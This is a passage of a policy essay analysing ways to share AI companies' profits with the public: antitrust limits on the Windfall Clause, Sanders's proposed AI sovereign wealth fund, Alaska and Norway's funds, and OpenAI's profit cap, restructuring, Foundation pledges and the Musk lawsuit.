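The Windfall Clause is less objectionable because the money goes to outsiders and each signatory keeps at least half of every extra dollar, but it still carries some risk. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI developers under European Union law and discussed the sharing of windfall profits. They concluded that several forms of cooperation could infringe Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, the threat of an antitrust investigation discourages AI labs from working together even on safety, according to an article in Lawfare.

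The safest form under antitrust law is a separate contract between each company and an independent distributor, on published terms that each company accepts or rejects on its own. The distributor's auditors should not share one company's figures with another. But a company then can't make its signature depend on its rivals signing too, so it loses the protection of an assurance contract. The distributor could write each contract to take effect only once five named companies had signed, but a regulator might see that as an agreement among the five, especially if they had negotiated the terms together. The companies could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

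Paying in shares could also leave one distributor owning part of every leading developer. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a fund that actively managed large stakes in several competing AI companies could attract antitrust scrutiny. Non-voting shares reduce this risk because the fund couldn't use them to press the companies to compete less. Making the investors in all AI companies the beneficiaries would be worse, because each company's owners would then profit from its rivals' success. The 2023 essay describes this option as "probably" an antitrust violation.

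The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects milder treatment under US antitrust law. A 2026 paper from the Mercatus Center explains that the case for cooperation is strongest in research that comes before commercial products and doesn't restrict competition later. An agreement to share the profits from finished products is unlikely to qualify. A law that made every rival pay would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with one another.

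## When governments impose the obligation

A legislature that requires every AI company to share its gains can usually repeal the obligation later, so it still matters who can change the terms. Governments have four main tools for imposing such an obligation.

| Tool | Who enforces it | How a later government can undo it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess-profits tax | The tax authority | Repeal the tax or cut the rate | Anyone the budget doesn't favour that year |
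| Levy paid in shares | The tax authority, then the state as a shareholder | Stop the levy, and sell or return the shares | People abroad, unless the law includes them |
| Public wealth fund | Its managers, under rules set by the legislature | Change the payout, or spend the savings | Non-residents, and later generations if the money runs out |
| Conditions on permits, subsidies or contracts | The agency that made the deal | Waive or renegotiate them, often without a vote | Anyone the deal doesn't name |

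India's 2% rule leaves the choice of projects to the company, but with these tools the government can choose who benefits.

### Taxing profits or taking shares

An excess-profits tax applies to whatever a company earns above a normal return. Suppose the law treats a 10% return on invested capital as normal and taxes the rest at 30%. A company with $400 billion of capital and $100 billion of profit would owe $18 billion on top of its ordinary taxes. The tax authority can demand the company's accounts and seize its property if it doesn't pay, which no private distributor can do.

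The United States taxed excess profits at up to 95% during the Second World War. Congress repealed the tax in November 1945, about two months after Japan formally surrendered, then introduced a milder one during the Korean War. The revenue went into the general budget, so no particular group had a legal claim to it. A tax on AI profits would work the same way unless Congress also gave some group, such as people who lost their jobs, a right to payment.

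Like a profit-based contract, a profits tax collects little or nothing when a developer spends all its income on computing. A levy in shares avoids this problem. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that US Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument for his own proposal, which he said would tax "not the profits" of the largest AI companies but their stock, which was "far more valuable". A share levy is also harder to reverse. Repeal would end future payments under a profits tax, but the state would keep any shares it had already collected.

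### Bargaining over permits and subsidies

A government can also ask for a share when a company needs something from it, as towns do when they negotiate with data centre developers. When the US Commerce Department offered subsidies for chip factories in 2023, it required companies that received more than $150 million to share part of any income far above their forecasts.

In 2025 the U.S. government approved the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in exchange for a "golden share". The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026) but gives the public no income. That August, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for that deal was doubtful.

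The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the largest of these bargains. In August 2025, Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel this money, $5.7 billion as factory subsidies not yet paid out and $3.2 billion through a programme for secure military chips. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80.

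The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. In exchange, and without a vote in Congress, it dropped the profit-sharing and repayment conditions that a previous administration had attached to $2.2 billion of grants.

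Both sides signed the agreement, but they did not have equal power. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The deal gave the public a valuable asset but no right to income from it. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, and if the government sells the asset, no statute directs the proceeds to citizens.

### What Sanders's bill would do

Sanders wants to take much larger stakes by law. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore cover suppliers such as NVIDIA as well as AI developers, unlike a windfall clause that only developers had signed.

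Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and its existing owners' stake would fall from 100% to 50%. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, which seems impossibly short for a company that uses AI throughout its products.

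Sanders calls the levy "one-time", but under the text it also applies to shares that a company issues later, including shares for employees. Each time, the company would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from investors. The company is now worth $110 billion and the fund's half $55 billion. The fund has gained $5 billion without investing anything, at the expense of the earlier private shareholders.

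A company that underpaid would owe additional shares, calculated as if the rate were 60%. The penalty for failing to file a return is $1 million, which would be trivial for most of these companies, but the company would still owe the levy.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. Those representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

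The bill is less definite about paying people. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing, but Congress would still have to vote for the money. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office says the law "would guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives, but the bill gives no citizen a right to a payment.

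Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists him as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, though Sanders could introduce it again.

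### OpenAI's paper and its reported offer

Two months earlier, in an April policy paper, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use their systems, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. On the web page that accompanies the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

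On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Trump administration that OpenAI and other leading American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a government fund. OpenAI's shares would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares, and the stake might be as low as 1%, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

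*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the conversations "very preliminary". Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. If OpenAI's offer depends on its rivals joining, any of them could stop it by refusing. The plan would probably also need an act of Congress.

Altman and Sanders both want the public to own shares in AI companies, but Altman told Sanders that he could not support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). Trump has also spoken warmly of making the public partners in the industry, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

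| Proposal or deal | What it is | Status in December 2026 | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% levy | A bill | In committee and about to lapse | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A company's policy paper | Published for discussion | No |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | An offer described in press reports | No announced agreement | No |
| Trump's sovereign wealth fund | A February 2025 executive order to plan one | No fund created under the order | Not against a company |
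| The Intel stake | A signed contract | The government owns shares | Yes, Intel and the government |

Trump's order did not mention AI. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said a president can't create such a fund by executive order.

### How much a public stake would pay

Suppose an AI company is worth $1.4 trillion. That is between Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in a funding round before its stock market listing and the $2 trillion that some of its investors hoped for, both reported by Gerut (2026). For the table, suppose also that the fund distributes 4% of its value each year, split equally among about 270 million American adults.

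| Public stake | Value of stake | Yearly distribution | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 billion | $2.8 billion | About $10 |
| 50% | $700 billion | $28 billion | About $104 |

Neither payment would replace a lost wage. A fund that distributes 4% of its value each year would need $6.75 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a year. The companies it invested in would have to be worth $13.5 trillion in total if it owned 50% of them, or $135 trillion if it owned 5%, which is more than the world's annual output.

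Sanders's office gets its figure of more than $1,000 per person by assuming a $7 trillion fund, which implies that the AI businesses covered are worth $14 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each person in the country, including children. This calculation treats investors' current valuation of AI businesses as money the fund could distribute.

The cash has to come from dividends or share sales. To pay the fund $28 billion in dividends on its 50% stake, the $1.4 trillion company would have to pay out $56 billion in total, because private shareholders own the other half. A developer that is still borrowing to buy chips couldn't easily afford this. Sanders's bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so Congress might authorise $350 billion while the fund held very little cash.

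Selling shares would solve the cash problem but shrink the stake. If the fund sold 4% of its remaining shares each year, a 50% stake would fall to about 33% after ten years. This isn't necessarily bad, since the money could go into other assets, but a fund created to influence AI companies would lose votes as it sold shares to pay citizens.

If AI share prices halved, the $7 trillion fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the payout would soon halve too, hurting people who had come to depend on it. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if their value falls. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

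### What Alaska and Norway protect

Alaska and Norway both save oil money, but their rules protect different things. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the principal, but it can spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority vote.

Alaska residents have received an annual dividend from the state's Permanent Fund since 1982. A formula in state law links the dividend to the fund's earnings, but politicians have not always followed it. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which reduced each resident's payment to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) that the legislature must still approve the money each year despite the formula.

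Alaska has protected the fund's savings much better than the dividend. A 2018 law limits withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, but the legislature still decides how to split that money between residents and public services. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund held more than $89 billion by then, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

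Norway puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and transfers part of the fund's value to the national budget instead of sending cheques to citizens. Since 2001, the main parties have accepted a guideline limiting the transfers, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

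The Fulcrum values Norway's fund at $2.1 trillion. A 3% withdrawal could provide about $63 billion a year, or more than $11,000 for each Norwegian. The 3% limit is a political agreement that a parliamentary majority could abandon. It has lasted partly because Norwegian governments can pay for pensions and hospitals without exceeding it.

Norway also spreads its risk. Its fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies and generally can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. Sanders's fund would begin with only 50% stakes in a few dozen AI businesses. OpenAI's proposal to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it would be safer, because the companies using AI might gain if competition made it cheap and its developers less profitable.

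An American fund could borrow from both models. Congress could limit withdrawals to a percentage of the fund's average value over several years, so that one bad year would not cause a sudden cut. It could also pass a permanent appropriation, as it has for Social Security benefits, which would let payments continue unless a later Congress voted to stop them. Under Sanders's bill, by contrast, people get nothing until Congress votes to pay them. A constitutional amendment would protect the payments more strongly, but 38 states would have to approve it.

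### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to let it release a profitable but risky product. DeHaven, quoted by Leddy, points out that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies. Axios raised the same concern about OpenAI's offer, which became public shortly after the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model.

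If delaying a dangerous model reduced the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 10%, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion and a fund with a 50% stake would lose $70 billion. People who expect a dividend might then oppose the delay too.

This objection is less persuasive against a small stake without votes. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when AI companies become more profitable. Another 5% would strengthen that interest only modestly. The bigger concern is that the state would own shares in only some companies and so have a reason to favour them. A fund that held the same percentage of every major developer would reduce that problem.

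Companies may want the state to have this conflict of interest. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that a state owner would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill bars the commission from using the fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still use other money.

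Sanders sees the votes as an additional way to regulate the industry. The commission could block a reckless release from inside a company even if no law prohibited it. With exactly half of the votes, however, the fund could block some decisions but would need support from other shareholders to impose its own. Its representatives, all with the same instructions, would also sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals.

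The commission might not stay independent either. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will could pressure them over which products the companies released or whom they hired. Giving the fund non-voting shares would remove most of this danger, but it would also remove the control that Sanders wants.

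Politicians could also use the payouts to win votes. Mike Dunleavy became Alaska's governor in 2018 after promising larger dividends, and their size has dominated many of the state's budget disputes. Raising payments before each election may leave less money for schools or later years. A fixed formula reduces this temptation if changing it requires a public vote in the legislature.

### Property rights and new investment

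Shareholders would probably challenge a 50% levy in court. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and the commentary *Wind of Change* calls a forced transfer of half the equity expropriation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, was a taking.

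The bill's drafters tried to avoid this problem by making the levy a tax, since courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states in proportion to their populations, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. However, the levy is always half of the company's shares, no matter how much AI business it does above the threshold, so judges might see it as a tax on property. The outcome is hard to predict, but a long lawsuit seems certain. A donated 5% stake avoids both questions if the company is genuinely free to refuse.

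DeHaven also objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill treats AI as a public resource too, on the grounds that companies trained it on humanity's books, art and computer code. That is a moral argument for sharing, but it does not give the government legal title to the companies. The contrast with Norway is also less sharp than DeHaven suggests, because Norway's fund also receives money from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits.

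The levy's effect on investment depends on whether investors expect another one. A single, unexpected tax on existing wealth can't discourage the work that created it. But Sanders's bill would also apply to companies that reach the threshold later. A robotics company would owe nothing at $199 million in sales and half its shares at $201 million. Its founders might limit its growth or sell it abroad to avoid the levy, although the bill is meant to prevent companies from escaping by moving their headquarters.

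The rule on new shares would burden existing private shareholders whenever a company issued shares to raise money. For every $10 billion raised, they would lose $5 billion to the fund, compared with $500 million if the fund had a 5% stake under the same rule. To get a large stake while deterring less investment, a government could take 5% at first and more only after the company's value had risen several times over. It could also let later share issues dilute the fund's stake like any other owner's.

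### Nothing for people abroad

All these American proposals are meant to benefit Americans. Sanders's bill would pay "the American people", and OpenAI's paper proposes a stake for citizens. But AI companies trained their models on the work of people in many countries. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* calls research on how AI can help people in low- and middle-income countries especially urgent, but a fund limited to Americans would not pay those people.

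Supporters can reply that voters are more likely to defend a fund that pays them, and that other governments can tax AI companies themselves. Congress could still reserve a fixed share for people abroad. If a $7 trillion fund distributed 5% a year and reserved a tenth of that, $35 billion a year would go abroad, or about $50 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Each American's payment would fall by about $100, from $1,020.

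It is also hard for other countries to tax American companies. Canada planned a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, but dropped it in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Most of the countries that AI might hurt have far less bargaining power than Canada.

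## Testing OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits "all of humanity", which in principle includes the people abroad whom an American public fund would leave out. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It has since promised to share its gains, first by capping investors' returns and later by giving the nonprofit a large shareholding. The nonprofit has also made a spending pledge.

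### The profit cap of 2019

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit would control. Investors and employees could receive returns only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds.

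Microsoft's profit caps did fall as a multiple of its investment. It invested $1 billion in 2019 for up to $20 billion of profits, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion, according to a January 2026 court ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). But the $60 billion cap was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. At that rate it would have reached about $1.1 trillion in January 2040, or 111 times the $10 billion invested. The essay *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* suggests describing OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than as a "capped-profit company".

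OpenAI's representative testified that the partnership's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and that the nonprofit would share in the profits only after investors had received that much. Suppose the total cap was exactly $250 billion. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion over its life, investors and employees would get $250 billion and the nonprofit $150 billion. If it paid out $240 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing.

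This was much firmer than a pledge, because a named organisation, the nonprofit, owned the excess profits. In exchange, after creating the partnership, the nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side, so control and the claim to excess profits were most of what it had left.

The weak point was the amendment rule. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes", and the board that would have to defend the nonprofit's claim also ran the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on payouts to investors. These limits stopped directors from voting themselves money but did much less to stop a board that needed capital from offering investors better terms. Outsiders also could not see the private contracts that set the caps.

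### Replacing the cap with shares

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would drop the cap. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". Investors were also pressing for change, and those in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

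The nonprofit kept control in the end, but OpenAI removed the cap on returns. On October 28, 2025, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the other 47%. All of them own ordinary stock with no limit on returns. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

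The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The further the price is above the threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets, but OpenAI's description gives neither the exact price nor the number of shares. Only the price at the end of the 15 years seems to count. If so, the Foundation would get no extra shares if OpenAI were worth $6 trillion in year ten but only $4 trillion in year 15.

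Microsoft, by contrast, has a contractual claim to part of OpenAI's revenue, up to $38 billion in total, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. OpenAI has to pay this share before it can distribute anything to shareholders, including the Foundation.

### Which arrangement pays the nonprofit more

Assume that OpenAI eventually pays out its whole value, *V*, to its owners, that the old caps add up to *C*, and that the Foundation keeps its 26%. Leave out the warrant, taxes and the timing of payments. Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. Under the new arrangement it receives 0.26*V*. The two are equal when:

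V = C / 0.74

If the caps total $250 billion, the old arrangement pays more once OpenAI is worth over $338 billion. If they total $1 trillion, it pays more once OpenAI is worth over about $1.35 trillion.

| Value paid out | Under the cap, if caps total $250 billion | Under the cap, if caps total $1 trillion | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
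| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any warrant shares |

At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the shares were worth more than the old claim only if the caps totaled more than $370 billion. The caps may well have exceeded that, since OpenAI had raised more money and Microsoft's largest cap was growing. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement described below gives the caps' total, so outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

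The table also understates the value of the old claim when the company's future is uncertain, because a claim on everything above a threshold gains value from uncertainty, as a stock option does. Suppose OpenAI is equally likely to end up worth $200 billion or $1.8 trillion, an average of $1 trillion, and the caps total $1 trillion. The old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $800 billion in the second, so its expected value is $400 billion, compared with $260 billion for the shares.

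The cap was therefore far better for the public if OpenAI has the extreme success that the Windfall Clause was designed for. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, with caps of $1 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90% to make up the difference. The shares are better if OpenAI does only moderately well, and they can produce money much sooner. Taylor stresses the timing, writing that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI could plausibly add that a company with capped returns might have raised less money and ended up worth less, but the difference in value would have to be large to outweigh the numbers in the bottom row.

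### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the two attorneys general pressed it. They had the legal power to obstruct the restructuring, so OpenAI could not rewrite its commitment on its own.

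Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed eight commitments as her conditions for not objecting. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, put his terms in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Their main terms overlap.

| Subject | What the term requires | Who can enforce it | What it leaves to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Both attorneys general, and the Foundation through its special Class N shares | Whether to give up the Class N shares |
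| Safety | The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and a Foundation committee can halt a release | Both attorneys general, and the Foundation | How much risk to accept |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors do not sit on the company's board | Both attorneys general | Who they are, and whether the others sit on both boards |
| Major changes | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | California's attorney general | Whether to agree to the change |
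| Help from the company | The company gives the Foundation reasonable access to its research, AI models and staff, without charge | The Foundation under its contract, and California's attorney general | What the Foundation needs |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | California's attorney general | What to measure |

California's terms are hard to change, since neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But only the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit are parties, so a clinic or a displaced worker can't sue under it, and a future attorney general with other priorities could decline to sue.

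The 21-day rule gives California advance notice of a sale but no power to veto it. To stop a sale, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to block it under charity law. The 21 days don't begin until California receives a notice containing all the material facts. California can also hire experts to examine the deal and charge the Foundation for their reasonable costs. These provisions help because three weeks is very little time to assess the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

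The promise of free help is the most precise benefit-sharing term in the agreement. If the Foundation and the company can't agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. In principle, if the Foundation asked for computing power and engineers to build a free medical tool for poor countries, the company would have to supply both.

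The same people would be on both sides of that request. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Another director was due to leave the company's board by October 28, 2026, which would leave six of the original eight on both boards. California requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. A lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed the agreement on the nonprofit's behalf.

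In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is some evidence that the nonprofit had tried, though his return within days supports Weissman's broader point. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics see many gaps in the deal's terms. OpenAI replies that no other company in the industry has stronger mission-focused governance. Even if that is true, OpenAI is comparing itself with rivals that mostly have no controlling charity.

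The terms protect control much better than they protect money. Neither document requires the company to pay a dividend or the Foundation to spend a minimum amount. The California agreement also states that it is the entire agreement between the two sides, so it excludes the Foundation's spending pledge.

### The Foundation's $25 billion pledge

On the day of the restructuring, Taylor announced that the Foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment" in two areas, but he gave no deadline. The first area is health, including open datasets and money for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from AI's risks, as cybersecurity protects banks and power grids.

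| | 2019 profit cap | 2025 shares and warrant | $25 billion pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must OpenAI or the Foundation give? | All profits above the caps | 26% of any dividend or sale proceeds, and perhaps more shares | $25 billion |
| What triggers it? | Investors reaching their caps | A dividend or sale; for the warrant, a tenfold share price after 15 years | Nothing stated |
| Who receives it? | The nonprofit | The Foundation | Projects the Foundation picks |
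| Who can compel it? | The nonprofit, or an attorney general protecting its assets | The Foundation, or an attorney general protecting its assets | Nobody |
| Who checks it? | Mainly OpenAI | The company's auditors | The Foundation |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI's board, with the investors concerned | The Foundation can sell its shares; changing the warrant needs its consent | The Foundation's board |

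The pledge is large, at about 15% of the Foundation's reported assets, but it has no deadline, so nobody can say that the Foundation has broken it. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the money.

In March 2026 the Foundation made a smaller promise that is easier to check, pledging to grant $1 billion (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The target date is the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). The plan also covers jobs and community programmes, which are outside the two original areas, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion.

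### The Foundation's assets and grants

OpenAI's first tax filing since the restructuring values the Foundation's interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. By that measure the Foundation, which started 2025 with about $14 million, is the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which obtained the filing.

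The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, equal to 0.02% of its year-end assets. That percentage is unfair to the Foundation, because it held the new shares for only the last nine weeks of the year. It awarded $40.5 million of the total in a single round in December, to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits' work includes technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

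This year's figures are a better test. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports another $9.5 million in June, which completed a $50 million fund OpenAI had promised to community groups. It also reports plans for a further $50 million later in the year. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. So the Foundation has kept its $1 billion promise if approved grants count, but probably not if only payments do. Counting approvals is reasonable because research grants often run for several years, provided the Foundation later publishes what it paid.

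Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid out about 1.1% of its assets last year, and American private foundations must distribute about 5% of theirs. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is still legally a public charity after the restructuring, so the 5% rule doesn't cover it. If it did, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year from its $167 billion in assets.

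The Foundation has fair reasons for starting slowly, since it had a tiny budget until last autumn and has only recently hired people to run its programmes. A charity that tried to give away $8.4 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. The Foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in shares of one company, and it can't use them to fund grants until it sells some, borrows against them or receives a dividend. These reasons will be less convincing in a few years, and no rule will then force the Foundation to speed up.

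Some charities also question the Foundation's independence. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had sent subpoenas to some of its nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. The subpoenas may discourage complaints about the Foundation from the organisations best placed to make them, particularly if they also hope for its grants.

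### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. No single document set out those terms, so he relied on OpenAI's founding papers, which said it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", and on messages between the founders.

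In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" or left to start something of their own. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also reassured Musk, but in November he wrote in private notes that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Other evidence favoured OpenAI. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

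Musk sued in August 2024. His main theory was breach of charitable trust, which in California requires a donor who intended to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI and its leaders had profited unfairly from his gifts. He chose unjust enrichment over a claim for breach of an implied contract. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI and its leaders. According to Business Chief, he wanted Altman and Brockman removed and $150 billion paid to the nonprofit.

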